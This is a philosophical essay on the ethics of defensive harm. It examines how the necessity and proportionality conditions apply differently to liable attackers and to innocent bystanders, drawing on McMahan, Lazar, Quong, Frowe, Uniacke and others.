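# Necessity and the lesser evil: the stricter test for harming people who are not liable

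## Liability and the lesser evil as justifications for harm

Morality and law generally forbid killing and injuring people, but both allow exceptions, most familiarly self-defence. Philosophers, mostly in work on self-defence and the ethics of war, explain many of these exceptions by one of two justifications. In some cases the person harmed has no right against the harm, usually because of something he has done. In other cases he does have such a right, but harming him is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm to others. The two justifications have different conditions, and the difference matters most to people who have done nothing to bring the harm on themselves.

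Two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) show the contrast. In Murder, Attacker is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy, and Victim can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. In Trolley, which Judith Jarvis Thomson adapted in 1985 from an example of Philippa Foot's, a runaway trolley is heading for five innocent people. Engineer, who is nearby, can turn it down a side track, where it will kill one person, Workman. Strict pacifists aside, almost everyone agrees that Victim may throw the grenade, and most people think that Engineer may turn the trolley.

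The number of lives saved cannot explain why Victim may kill Attacker in Murder, since one person dies either way. The usual explanation is that Attacker is *liable* to be killed, which means that in these circumstances he has no right that Victim not kill him, so killing him does not wrong him. He has no ground for complaint and no claim to compensation, and he may not fight back. Some theorists hold that he forfeits his right by attacking, others that the right never covered a case like his. Theorists also disagree about what makes a person liable, but Attacker is liable on all the main accounts, because he is fully to blame for a direct threat to an innocent person.

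Nothing of the kind is true of Workman. He is a *bystander*, someone who is not liable to any harm and has no part in creating the threat. He keeps his right not to be killed, and Engineer overrides it. Engineer has a *lesser-evil justification*: she may harm a person who keeps his right because she thereby prevents much greater harm. To *infringe* a right is to act against it, with or without justification, and to *violate* it is to do so without justification. Engineer infringes Workman's right and does not violate it. (Thomson uses the words in this way; some later writers keep "infringement" for the justified cases.)

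Killing a person can also meet one justification but not the other. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, imagines a man who can save an innocent victim only by killing the villain attacking her. If the villain were a famous surgeon on whom five other lives depended, he would still be liable to be killed, though killing him would not be the lesser evil. However, killing a liable person is not always permissible. McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* (2014), describes a member of a terrorist organisation who is about to commit a murder but who, if he lives, will disarm a bomb that would otherwise kill hundreds. A police sniper who knew this ought not to shoot, even though the man has forfeited his right not to be killed.

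### What remains of an overridden right

Because Workman's right persists, Engineer must prevent far more harm than she causes, not just save more lives than she takes. How much more has long been disputed. McMahan requires that killing some innocent people be the only way to avert a "substantially" greater harm. His main example is the tactical bombers, a crew of five fighting a just war of humanitarian intervention. By destroying a military target they will save 100 civilians, but the explosion will throw debris across a border and kill five villagers in a neutral country. The ratio is 20 to one, compared with five to one in Trolley. McMahan does not treat the higher ratio as conclusive, because Engineer redirects an existing threat while the bombers create a new one, but he suspects that this difference matters less than the numbers.

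The surviving right also explains why many people think that a justifiably harmed bystander has a claim to compensation. In Rodin's example, a man rushing to save an infant teetering at the edge of a cliff knocks down a bystander and bruises his ribs. The rescuer acts rightly, but the bystander still has a claim to some apology or compensation. Neither the villain in Rodin's other case nor the villain's estate has any such claim.

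Who should pay compensation is less clear. McMahan considers a passer-by who finds a diabetic in a coma, breaks into the nearest house and takes insulin to save the diabetic's life. Tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs, would make the passer-by pay the owner. McMahan thinks the fairest arrangement would be a fund to which everyone contributes, and that without one the diabetic should pay because he benefited. He says the same about a variant in which the sacrifice is so large that the owner would have had no duty to make it even if he had been at home. If McMahan is right, a bystander's claim to compensation does not imply that the person who justifiably harmed him must pay it, much less that this person was liable to attack.

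### Whether Workman may fight back

That last step matters because philosophers disagree about whether people in Workman's position may resist. In Defensive Trolley, Workman can use a grenade to destroy the switch before Engineer turns it. Doing so will kill Engineer and leave the five to die. Many people who deny that Attacker may fight back in Murder feel that Workman may throw the grenade.

Uwe Steinhoff defends that intuition in *The Liability of Justified Attackers* (2016), using McMahan's example of the bombers to argue that justified attackers are liable. The villagers threatened nobody, so they have forfeited neither their right to life nor their right to defend it. Steinhoff had already pointed out in *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors* (2014) that the bombers could turn back, and they are the ones who force a choice between their lives and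 the villagers'. On this view, a good reason for attacking innocent people does not restore the attacker's own right against attack.

McMahan objects that this would permit far too many people to attack the bombers. If the bombers have no right against attack, then neutral outsiders may shoot them down, and so may the soldiers who threaten the 100 civilians the bombers are trying to save. Steinhoff answers that the lack of a right does not by itself justify anything. A 500-year-old oak has no right against him, but that does not justify his felling it. He argues that the villagers have a reason to shoot, as perhaps do people with special ties to them, but that a neutral outsider does not.

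He then supposes that 500 other villagers, each with an anti-aircraft gun, will try to protect the five, and that the bombers can reach their target only by killing all 500. On McMahan's account, the 500 become liable by threatening the bombers, so the bombers may kill them, and the five as a side effect, to save 100 people. This is a hard case for McMahan, but it depends on the assumption that one may kill any number of liable people, and McMahan has since proposed a further limit on killing many attackers.

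Jonathan Quong defends a similar permission on different grounds. He denies that Engineer is liable, because she does not treat Workman as though he had no rights. But he thinks Workman may give his own life more weight than a neutral observer would, and that this *agent-relative* permission allows him to kill Engineer, at least when doing so does not prevent the rescue of the five. McMahan once held a similar view about the villagers but gave it up, because a permission strong enough to cover killing justified attackers would also cover killing people who threaten nobody. Suppose you can escape a murderer only by crossing a narrow, wobbly public bridge, and a stranger is sitting in the middle of it. Few people think you may shake her off. Quong had replied to a version in which you merely run onto the bridge and she falls. He argued that the stranger has a prior claim to the space, so you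 would be saving yourself by using something of hers. McMahan finds this strained, since sitting on a public bridge does not give anyone an exclusive right to it.

McMahan's position lies in between. Workman may not kill Engineer, but he may jam the switch if he can do so without hurting anyone, even though the five will then die. Had Workman controlled the switch, he would not have had to turn the trolley toward himself, and it seems to follow almost directly that he may stop someone else from doing so. McMahan adds that deaths caused by preventing a rescue weigh less than deaths caused by killing, though with enough lives at stake even jamming the switch would be wrong. He does not claim to have decisive arguments for the ban on killing.

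Helen Frowe thinks Workman may not even jam the switch. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, Frowe (2018) argues that people are ordinarily required, and not merely permitted, to act on a lesser-evil justification for the sake of others. She treats turning the trolley as a rescue, and holds that people have a duty to rescue when it doesn't demand too great a sacrifice. If Engineer is morally required to turn the trolley, Frowe reasons, Workman is not permitted to stop her. He also may not kill Engineer to save himself once the five are safe, since she is not liable and her death would not be the lesser evil. Most writers on the question, including Thomson, think Engineer may decline to turn the trolley. Anyone who agrees with them can reject Frowe's claim that Workman may not jam the switch and still accept that he may not kill Engineer.

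### Necessity and the two kinds of proportionality

Both justifications require that the harm be *necessary*, meaning that no available alternative offers a morally better balance between harm prevented and harm inflicted. If Victim could stop Attacker just as surely by breaking his arm, killing him would be unnecessary and therefore wrong. Under an older definition, a defensive act was necessary if it was the least harmful of the means most likely to succeed. McMahan rejects this definition in *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016) because a defender sometimes ought to accept a slightly lower chance of success to avoid inflicting a much worse harm.

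A harm can be necessary but disproportionate. Necessity compares one course of action with the others available, while proportionality compares the harm with the good it achieves. In a case called Slap, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can prevent it only by killing Angela with a flamethrower. Killing Angela would be necessary to prevent the slap, but far out of proportion to it.

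How the comparison goes depends on who suffers the harm. In Grenade, Andy attacks Victor, and Victor can defend himself by throwing a grenade that will harm both Andy and a bystander, Billy. It would be a mistake to add up all the harm the grenade does and set the total against the harm to Victor. McMahan's proposal, which has become standard, is to make two separate judgements:

- *Narrow proportionality* limits the harm that Victor may do to Andy, who is liable to some harm but not to any amount of it.
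- *Wide proportionality* limits the harm that Victor may do to Billy, who is not liable to any, given the good that Victor achieves.

Victor may do more harm to Andy than Andy threatens to do to him, but he may harm Billy only for the sake of a good considerably greater than that harm. Suppose that Andy is trying to murder Victor and that the grenade would kill both Andy and Billy. Andy's death would be proportionate in the narrow sense, but Billy's would not be proportionate in the wide sense, because one innocent person would die to save one other. Victor therefore may not throw the grenade. If Andy were about to kill a large crowd, Billy's death might also be proportionate.

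Rodin concludes that liability and narrow proportionality are the same thing. A person is liable only to a particular harm in particular circumstances, and calling her liable to it already implies that it is not excessive. Harm beyond that limit needs another justification, and can sometimes be justified as the lesser evil. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, applies this to people who impose a serious risk on others in the reasonable but mistaken belief that they may. Such a person is liable to harm equal to the harm she risks causing multiplied by her degree of responsibility. If she is half responsible for threatening a death, she is liable to harm half as bad as death. A defender who kills her must justify the remaining harm as a lesser evil than letting her kill her victim.

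### Attackers one at a time, bystanders together

Numbers also count differently in the two kinds of proportionality. If fifty villains attack one innocent person, each is liable to be killed, and the usual view is that the defender may kill all fifty if he has to. Frances Kamm tests proportionality by considering "what would have to be done to each wrongdoer one at a time", and if no single comparison is disproportionate, neither is the whole defence.

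The reasoning is that liability depends on a comparison between one attacker and his victim. Whether the seventh villain has lost his right not to be harmed depends on what he is doing and how responsible he is for it, and the presence of forty-nine others does not restore that right. A lesser-evil justification, by contrast, compares whole outcomes. Every bystander keeps the right, so every bystander's injury counts against the act, and injuring two bystanders like Billy is harder to justify than injuring one. Indirect losses count too. If the bruised man in Rodin's rescue case were a surgeon whose injured ribs kept him from working, the rescuer's justification would also have to account for the effects of his absence.

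Many philosophers find it hard to accept that there is no upper limit on the number of attackers one may kill, particularly when the attackers are only partly to blame. Kerah Gordon-Solmon holds that not all of them are liable. Rodin and Patrick Tomlin suggest that the badness of so many deaths can outweigh the justification that liability provides. Neither solution has won general agreement, but both preserve the contrast with bystanders, since almost nobody doubts that harms to bystanders add up from the first one.

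Even when everyone who might be harmed is liable, necessity must be judged across all of them together. In one of Tomlin's examples, Attacker and Villain independently try to kill Victim. Victim can disable Attacker with 10 units of harm or Villain with 20, and disabling either will scare off the other. Each harm may be proportionate on its own, but inflicting both would be unnecessary, and Victim should disable Attacker because that does less harm.

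Proportionality has a narrow and a wide form. Writers on defensive harm usually treat necessity as a single condition, but there are signs that it may not be one. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, distinguishes the necessity that a justification requires from the necessity that affects which rights an attacker forfeits. On this view, innocent aggressors lose only their right against necessary defence, while culpable ones also lose certain rights against unnecessary defence. Billy has lost no rights. Suppose that Victor could spare either Andy or Billy an injury by running some extra risk himself, and that he ought to run a greater risk for Billy. This could be because a single necessity test gives Billy's injuries more weight, or because harming people who are not liable has to pass a stricter necessity test.

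## How the necessity test weighs harm to attackers and to bystanders

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Seth Lazar proposed roughly this kind of single test, in which Billy's injuries weigh more than Andy's. By then philosophers had written a great deal about liability and proportionality but had largely neglected necessity. Lazar starts from the everyday notion of necessity and revises it each time he finds a case in which it gives the wrong result.

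### From least harm to a marginal comparison

In the everyday sense, a defensive harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker. The criminal law usually uses the same test, which makes sense in a statute because a defendant who pleads self-defence is charged with harming one particular person. As a moral principle, however, the test leaves out harm to anyone other than the attacker.

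Suppose that Defender can stop Attacker by shooting her in the arm or in the leg. The two wounds would be equally bad for her, but a shot at the leg might also hit Bystander, so Defender should aim at the arm. To show that this is a matter of necessity and not just proportionality, Lazar supposes that Defender is protecting nine other people as well as himself. Injuring Bystander might well be proportionate then, but it would still be wrong, because shooting Attacker in the arm would save the same ten people without that injury. The necessity condition must therefore cover harm to anyone.

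It cannot count everyone's harm equally, however. Suppose that the wound to the arm would be worse for Attacker than the other shot would be for Attacker and Bystander put together. If Defender simply minimised the total, he would have to shoot toward Bystander. Lazar thinks this is plainly mistaken, since Attacker's interests count for less than those of Bystander, who has nothing to do with the fight. What Defender should avoid is unnecessary *morally weighted harm*, which is harm counted more or less heavily according to the moral standing of the person who suffers it and the way it comes about. (The Geneva Conventions' First Additional Protocol contains an extreme version of this weighting, in a rule on choosing between similar military targets that counts only harm to civilians.)

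Lazar then considers whose knowledge determines whether a harm is necessary. In one case, Defender shoots Attacker dead, with no way of knowing that a hidden button under his desk would raise an impenetrable barrier. In another, he shoots her in the leg and severs an artery, and she bleeds to death, although a bullet to the head would by a fluke have lodged safely in her skull. Given all the facts, both killings were unnecessary. By the same standard, a man who throws a grenade when he could have used a rifle does nothing unnecessary if, by luck, Attacker survives and Bystander is unhurt.

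These verdicts are the reverse of what most people would say. Lazar adds that a bullet in exactly the right place will almost always disable an attacker without killing her. If all the facts counted, killing in self-defence would almost never be necessary, and the result would be close to pacifism. For justifying defence, he judges necessity by the evidence available to a reasonable person in Defender's position, and he counts the risk of harm instead of the harm that results. He does not deny that a fact-based standard may have some use in moral theory.

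The definition still leaves out how likely each option is to work. Suppose that Defender has a 0.9 chance of averting the threat to his life if he shoots Attacker dead, and a 0.5 chance if he disarms her, which would only break one of her ribs. Disarming her can avert the threat and risks less harm, so the definition requires him to disarm her. It would require this even if disarming her had only a 0.1 chance of working, which gives his interest in surviving almost no weight.

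One revision would let Defender maximise his chance of success, as long as the harm is proportionate, and forbid only harm that he could avoid without lowering that chance. This would permit too much harm. If killing Attacker had a 0.9 chance of success and disarming her, which would break her rib, had a 0.85 chance, Defender could kill her. The result is worse when a bystander is involved. Suppose that Attacker threatens two people and will use Bystander as a human shield if Defender shoots. Shooting may be proportionate because two lives are at stake, so even a slightly higher chance of success would justify the danger to Bystander. Requiring the less harmful option to have only a "similar" chance of success would not help much, because the same problem would arise as soon as the difference was just too large to count as similar.

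Lazar concludes that no fixed cut-off will work and that Defender has to weigh harm and protection together. In his final definition, a defensive harm is necessary if a reasonable person with Defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra protection it gives the victims justifies the extra morally weighted harm it risks. In the example, this *marginal comparison* means asking whether an extra 0.4 chance of survival justifies killing Attacker instead of breaking her rib. Harm to Defender counts too. If disarming her were certain to work but would break his arm, he would have to consider whether avoiding that injury justified killing her.

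### The comparison in numbers

Lazar writes each option as a pair of numbers: the morally weighted risk of harm inflicted, then the morally weighted risk of harm averted. If the options are [10, 10] and [11, 10], the second inflicts an extra unit of harm that achieves nothing, so it is unnecessary on both the everyday notion of necessity and Lazar's. If they are [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second averts four more units of harm but inflicts five more. Lazar rejects it too, because one of those five units serves no purpose.

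These examples could separate necessity from proportionality more clearly. In Lazar's scheme, an option is disproportionate if it inflicts more weighted harm than it averts, so [11, 10] and [15, 14] would be impermissible even if Defender had no other way to protect himself. A choice between [5, 10] and [10, 14] shows the difference better. Each option is proportionate and would be permissible if the only alternative were to do nothing. But [10, 14] is unnecessary, because it inflicts five more units of weighted harm than [5, 10] and averts only four more.

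Moral weight affects the first number in each pair, so the same rule protects Bystander more than Attacker. Suppose that Defender can avert 90 units of harm by inflicting one weighted unit on Attacker, or 95 units by a method that also breaks somebody's wrist. (The figures are invented.) If the wrist is Attacker's, her liability might reduce the weight of the injury to two units. Defender then chooses between [1, 90] and [3, 95], and may break her wrist. If the wrist is Bystander's, the same injury might count for 14 units. Defender then chooses between [1, 90] and [15, 95], and may not break it, even though doing so would be proportionate.

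Because the weight depends on liability, it also depends on how confident Defender can be that the person he harms is liable. Someone who faces an unprovoked lethal attack outside war usually has good reason to be confident, but soldiers usually don't. They seldom know how much a particular enemy soldier contributes to the war or how responsible he is for it, they may be wrong about the justice of their own cause, and they often endanger civilians. Lazar argues that necessity, applied as in individual self-defence, would therefore rule out most of the killing that people accept in justified wars. He infers that war has a more permissive standard. This conflicts with McMahan's view that the same principles govern killing in war and in individual self-defence. One could instead keep the stricter standard and accept that far less killing in war is justified, but Lazar finds that implausible.

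Military tradition gives the deaths of enemy soldiers very little weight. Thomas Hurka observes in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) that, on standard military views, killing a hundred or even a thousand enemy soldiers to save one of one's own is not disproportionate. When people's injuries weigh almost nothing, the necessity condition forbids little except harm that achieves nothing. It can still justify the ban on explosive bullets, for instance, because an ordinary bullet is enough to disable a soldier. The more people's injuries weigh, the more often a defender has to accept a less effective option to spare them.

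### Accepting a lower chance of success to spare a bystander

McMahan independently reached much the same view as Lazar, through counterexamples to the older definition, which puts the chance of success first. In the simplest, a victim has two ways of stopping a culpable attacker from killing her, and both are certain to work. She can break his arm, or she can use a method that incapacitates him without hurting him but breaks a bystander's finger as a side effect. The broken finger is the lesser harm, but she ought to break the attacker's arm, because he has made himself liable to that injury and the bystander is not liable to any.

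In the next case, two culpable attackers threaten the victim's life. If she kills them both, she has a 99 percent chance of surviving but will certainly suffer a minor injury. She can instead incapacitate them harmlessly and escape all injury for certain, but this will kill an innocent bystander. Sparing the attackers is more likely to succeed, protects her more completely and does less harm in total. The bystander's death would also be only a side effect, whereas killing the attackers would be a means of saving her. Yet McMahan thinks it clear that she must kill the attackers. However, proportionality already explains this verdict, just as it explains why Victor may not throw a grenade that would kill Billy.

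To show that necessity makes a difference of its own, McMahan needs a case in which both options are proportionate. Ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party can kill all ten attackers, which has a 99 percent chance of saving the 100. Alternatively, the third party can kill just one attacker, which is certain to save the 100 but will also kill two innocent bystanders as a side effect. Saving 100 people is presumably enough to justify two deaths. According to the older definition, the third party should kill the one attacker and the two bystanders, because nothing else is as likely to succeed. McMahan thinks the third party should kill the ten attackers and accept the slightly lower chance of success.

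McMahan's verdict implies a heavy discount on harm to attackers, if their deaths can be added up. Killing the ten attackers leaves a 1 percent chance that 100 people will die, which is one death on average. It also kills nine more attackers than the alternative does, but spares two bystanders. If a bystander's death counts the same as a victim's, the verdict requires that an attacker's death count for less than a ninth as much. If a bystander's death counts for more than a victim's, the discount can be smaller, but an attacker's death must still count for less than two ninths of a bystander's. McMahan does not do this rough calculation, and people who judge attackers one at a time may refuse to add up their deaths.

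A bystander's life does not outweigh every gain in the chance of success. McMahan's *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (2016) gives another example, in which soldiers are trying to save 100 civilians. One method is certain to work but will kill a bystander. The other will kill no bystanders but has only an 80 percent chance of working. The soldiers can try only one. With the second method, an average of 20 civilians would die. McMahan does not think killing the bystander is unnecessary, because the soldiers cannot get the much better chance of success without it.

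He calls this the *trade-off interpretation* of necessity, because a defender may have to trade some chance of success for a better balance of harms. He once treated it as a further principle alongside the traditional requirement, but now thinks that was a mistake and that it is the correct reading of the requirement itself.

A liability justification does not seem to always take priority over a lesser-evil justification. If it did, that would explain these cases more simply, since killing the ten attackers has a liability justification and killing the two bystanders has only a lesser-evil one. But it would also mean that a defender may never harm a bystander when harming attackers would be enough. McMahan tests this idea with a case called Kill or Bruise, in which a highly culpable attacker will kill Victim unless she either kills him or incapacitates him harmlessly in a way that gives an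 innocent bystander a painful bruise. It seems clear that she ought to bruise the bystander.

A bruise to the bystander carries more weight than an equal bruise to the attacker, perhaps much more, but not more than the attacker's life. If liability justifications had absolute priority, the defender would have to kill the attacker to spare the bystander the bruise, since only the attacker has done anything to lose his rights.

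McMahan believes that no one can be liable to unnecessary harm, which he sees as a possible complication for Kill or Bruise. If he is right, Victim has no liability justification for killing the attacker, so the two kinds of justification do not conflict. That would weaken the case as an argument about which justification takes priority, but not as evidence about how much each harm weighs, because killing the attacker is unnecessary only if his death, even after the discount for his guilt, is worse than the bystander's bruise.

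### Turning necessity questions into proportionality questions

Neither Lazar nor McMahan offers a formula for the weights, but McMahan does offer a method for making the comparisons. He illustrates it with a variant called Kill or Allow Bruising, in which Victim can either kill her attacker and escape unharmed, or incapacitate him harmlessly and suffer a painful bruise from his attempt to kill her. McMahan suggests setting aside the option of submitting, and assuming that she will use the less harmful defence unless she has a reason to do more. Killing the attacker would then only prevent a bruise. Killing someone to prevent a bruise is disproportionate, even if he is attempting murder, so killing him is unnecessary.

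The answer may be different if the less harmful defence would leave Victim with two broken legs. It may well be proportionate to kill a would-be murderer to stop him breaking both her legs, and if so, killing him is necessary. Even then, McMahan thinks she may choose to let him break her legs instead. He suspects that a third party with a duty to protect her could not make that choice for her, at least if killing the attacker would be no worse for the third party than the less harmful defence.

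Lazar also allows that several options can be necessary in his sense. Suppose that Defender can shoot Attacker dead, behead her with a sword, or disarm her by breaking her arm. Shooting is the most likely to save him, and the other two have equal, lower chances. Beheading is unnecessary because disarming her gives him the same chance of survival and does much less harm. Shooting may be necessary because it protects him better, and disarming may be necessary because it is better than doing nothing. If he is especially reluctant to kill, he may disarm her.

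The same method can settle cases that depend on very small probabilities. In Paraplegia, someone only slightly negligent, such as a driver, will leave Victim paralysed unless she defends herself. Killing him is certain to prevent this, while a harmless alternative has a 99.9 percent chance of doing so. McMahan takes the harmless alternative as the default and asks whether Victim may kill a minimally culpable person to remove the remaining 0.1 percent risk of paralysis. If that would be disproportionate, the killing is unnecessary, even though nothing else would make her completely safe. Philosophers disagree about whether the killing would also wrong him.

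When there are more than two options, McMahan suggests starting with a default option, the one that does the least harm, or perhaps the least harm to people who are not liable. The defender compares the default with each of the other options in turn and rejects any that is disproportionate as an alternative to it. If an option is morally better than the default, it becomes the new default. The option that remains at the end is necessary.

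McMahan raises a powerful objection to his own procedure. Option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because something may matter in comparing A with C that did not matter in the other comparisons. If C is in fact better than A, the procedure can discard C and reach the wrong answer. McMahan takes the point from Larry Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, which is about whether "better than" is transitive, that is, whether A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C.

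A series of options of the kind Temkin discusses shows how this might happen. The first option kills one bystander, the next paralyses ten, the next makes a hundred people each lose a leg, and so on, until the last bruises millions. At each step, it may seem better to inflict a slightly worse injury on far fewer people. Someone who compared the options step by step would therefore end up choosing to kill the one bystander. But many people who compared the first and last options directly would say it is better to bruise the millions.

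McMahan replies that the problem is quite general and may affect every method of ranking defensive options, though he concedes that a method that avoided it would be preferable. Lazar's definition is less exposed to the problem because it compares each harmful option with every less harmful one, without discarding any. But the definition still assumes that morally weighted harm puts the options in a consistent order, which is questionable in a case like the one about bruises.

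### Whether necessity is a separate condition

Even if a necessity question can always be turned into a proportionality question, Hurka would keep the two conditions apart, because a war can meet either one and fail the other. He had already noted that the necessity conditions in just war theory, the traditional theory of when states may go to war and how they may fight, are comparative versions of the proportionality conditions. For example, to decide whether a war is a last resort, we have to ask whether its additional benefits over diplomacy justify its additional harms. Diplomacy may achieve less, or it may fail and give an aggressor time to rearm.

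Lazar assesses proportionality by comparing an option with doing no harm, which is usually also one of the alternatives that the necessity test covers. An option that passes the necessity test therefore usually passes the proportionality test too, except when every available option is disproportionate. Suppose Attacker is about to break Defender's wrist, and Defender's foot is on a pressure pad. If Defender leaves his foot there, a dart will kill Attacker, and if he lifts it, a different dart will put her in hospital for a year. He ought to lift his foot because that does less harm, but a year in hospital is far too much harm to inflict to save a wrist. In Lazar's view, Defender would be choosing the lesser of two wrongs and could not claim to be justified in self-defence.

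Failing the necessity test also has different consequences from failing the proportionality test. McMahan points out in *Proportionate Defense* that a victim whose defence is proportionate but unnecessary has another way to avoid the harm. If her defence is necessary but disproportionate, she has no permissible choice except to submit.

In his 2021 book *The Ethics of War and the Force of Law*, and again in *Reply to Critics* (2023), Steinhoff accepts that the two conditions are separate in self-defence but argues that just war theory has to combine them. He finds support in the legal defence of necessity, which allows people to break the law to avoid a greater evil and which he describes as a balancing of interests. If a less harmful method is too unreliable, he writes, it is "thus disproportionate". He seems to think that once the balancing includes every alternative, a separate necessity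 condition is redundant.

Suzanne Uniacke replied in *In Defence of Necessity* (2023) that this confuses two judgements. Suppose children are suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car, and you could smash the window with someone else's valuable antique war club or with a screwdriver. To decide whether you need the club, you compare how well the two tools break toughened glass. To decide whether using it is proportionate, you compare the damage to the club and the car with the danger to the children. If you also had a brick that would break the glass just as quickly, using the club would still be proportionate, since the children matter much more than an antique, but it would be unnecessary.

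Uniacke anticipates the response that damaging the club is disproportionate after all, because using the brick is the lesser evil. She thinks this changes what is being weighed. Someone who ruins the club when a brick is available makes a different mistake from someone who smashes a car window to retrieve some wilting flowers. She finds the same distinction in lesser-evil cases. If the trolley has an emergency brake that you have not pulled, you cannot justify turning the trolley toward one person by pointing out that you are saving five. An act can also be necessary without being proportionate. In *Dudley and Stephens*, an 1884 English case, two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court denied that the killing was the lesser evil.

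These examples give good reason to keep the two questions apart. Uniacke's further claim, that judgements of necessity are mainly predictions about what will work, is harder to accept. It fits the choice between the club and the brick because both will break the glass and only one is valuable. But prediction cannot settle whether the third party in McMahan's example should kill ten attackers with a 99 percent chance of success or one attacker and two bystanders with certainty. McMahan stipulates how many people each option will kill and how likely it is to work, so the remaining question is the moral one of whose deaths count for more. Uniacke acknowledges that deciding whether a method is too risky involves evaluation, but she does not think it is chiefly a matter of comparative moral value, though it often is when the alternatives endanger different people.

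Merging the conditions would not remove the need to decide which alternatives count. The money the United States spent on the 1991 Gulf War might have done more good as development aid to Africa. Hurka thinks the war could still have been a last resort, because aid to Africa is not another way of reversing an invasion of Kuwait. McMahan imagines a state that can either fight a war to save 10,000 people from being killed or use the same resources to eradicate a disease and save 100,000. He thinks it may be wrong to fight the war, but not because the war is unnecessary or disproportionate. A merged condition would also have to exclude such alternatives, or it would become a general duty to do the most good.

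James Pattison takes an intermediate position in *In Defence of Jus Ad Bellum Criteria* (2023). He agrees that, in an ideal account of the morality of war, all the conditions for going to war reduce to proportionality. But he would keep last resort and the others as separate criteria for the non-ideal circumstances in which states make these decisions. On that view, the dispute is more about how to present the relevant considerations to people who must act on them than about which considerations matter.

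For bystanders, comparing the alternatives at the margin matters more than whether that comparison has its own name. Suppose one plan would save 100 people and kill one bystander, while another would save 101 and kill two. Considered alone, the second plan saves more than 50 people for each bystander it kills, well above the ratio in McMahan's bomber case. But compared with the first, it kills one more bystander to save one more person, which falls well short of what a lesser-evil justification requires. Lazar suspects that meeting his necessity condition is required, and perhaps sufficient, for a lesser-evil justification, whereas Rodin thinks such justifications are more like proportionality in self-defence. The example supports Lazar's claim that the condition is required, since an overall ratio would permit the second bystander's death and only a comparison between the plans rules it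 out.

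## Four senses in which necessity can be stricter for bystanders

Comparing options at the margin protects bystanders partly because their injuries weigh more than an attacker's. But extra weight is only one thing that people could mean by saying that necessity is stricter for bystanders. They could be making any of four claims:

1. Each unit of harm to a bystander weighs more than the same harm to an attacker.
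2. A person must give up more to avoid harming a bystander.
3. More alternatives count when the harm would fall on a bystander.
4. Unnecessary harm wrongs a bystander more than it wrongs an attacker.

These claims are easy to confuse because many examples support several of them at once. The best test is a pair of cases that differ only in whether the person harmed is an attacker or a bystander. The claims about weight, cost and wronging all pass this test, but the claim about alternatives mostly fails. The claim about cost may turn out to be the claim about weight in another form.

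### How much each injury weighs

In McMahan's example, a victim ought to stop her attacker by breaking his arm rather than by a method that breaks a bystander's finger. If the arm instead belonged to a second bystander, both methods would still be certain to work and neither would burden the victim, but she ought to choose the one that breaks the finger. Since only the owner of the arm has changed, the difference must lie in how much the broken arm counts morally, not in the necessity test itself.

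Other examples are harder to interpret. In Ledge, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a culpable attacker, Villain, threatens Victim's life. Victim can save himself either by pushing Villain off a ledge, which will break Villain's leg, or by jumping off, which will break his own arm. A broken leg is the worse injury, but it seems that Victim may push Villain. If instead Victim can escape only by jumping or by barging past a bystander, who will fall and break her leg, he ought to jump.

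The bystander clearly has more protection than Villain, and there are two possible reasons. Her broken leg may matter more morally than his would, or Victim may owe her a larger sacrifice than he owes someone who is trying to kill him, regardless of how much each injury matters. Choosing between these explanations requires an account of what people owe their attackers.

### How much the agent must give up

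Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong gave such an account in *Necessity, Moral Liability, and Defensive Harm* (2012). They argue that a person responsible for an unjust threat forfeits his right not to be killed but keeps a *humanitarian right*, which is a claim to urgently needed help, and to protection from serious harm, from people who can provide it with little sacrifice. Because this right rests on need rather than conduct, even a culpable attacker cannot forfeit it. He is therefore only partly liable to be killed, and a defender who could avoid killing him with little sacrifice must do so.

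Quong developed the idea in his 2020 book *The Morality of Defensive Force*, and *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force* (Fabre 2021) examines it in detail. In the case Two Options, Albert has begun a life-threatening attack on Betty at a party, and she can either kill him or go home. Quong thinks she must go home, because leaving is only a small burden to her and saves Albert's life. He compares this with a case in which Albert falls into a lake while attacking Betty. If she can pull him out without unreasonable burden, and he will then be unable to attack her again, she has a duty to rescue him. Prisoners convicted of murder likewise have a right to be rescued from a prison fire.

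Under the humanitarian right, Albert can ask only small sacrifices of Betty. If she could leave the party only by jumping from a high window and breaking both her legs, the humanitarian right would not require her to leave. Albert's right not to be killed might have required it, but he has forfeited that right.

Now suppose Betty can stop Albert only by a method that will kill another guest and leave Albert unharmed. The guest has a humanitarian right too, but she also keeps the ordinary right not to be killed, which does not lapse when respecting it becomes burdensome. Betty must jump from the window to spare her. If the window is locked, Betty may not kill the guest even to save her own life, since one death would not be a lesser evil than the other. The guest's right may have a limit, but that limit depends on how much harm her death would prevent, not on whether Betty can spare her without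 much harm to herself.

This makes the claim about sacrifice partly independent of the claim about weight. If Betty only had to discount Albert's injuries, the sacrifice she owed him would grow with the harm he faced. Suppose his death counted for a tenth as much as hers. She would have to accept any injury less than a tenth as bad as death to avoid killing him, but only a much smaller injury to avoid breaking his arm. On Firth and Quong's account, she never owes him more than a small sacrifice, however serious the harm to him.

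However, the fixed limit gives an odd result when the attacker has made a reasonable mistake. In *Liability and Necessity*, Frowe discusses a case of McMahan's in which the police have warned people in a remote area that a murderer is hiding nearby. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, knocks at a farmhouse to use the phone. Resident takes him for the murderer and tries to shoot him. The twin can kill her or jump off the porch, out of her line of fire. Frowe thinks he ought to jump even if he will break his leg. A broken leg is presumably more than a low cost, so the humanitarian right does not require him to jump. Firth and Quong cannot raise the limit on the grounds that Resident is barely to blame, because they base the right on need, not responsibility.

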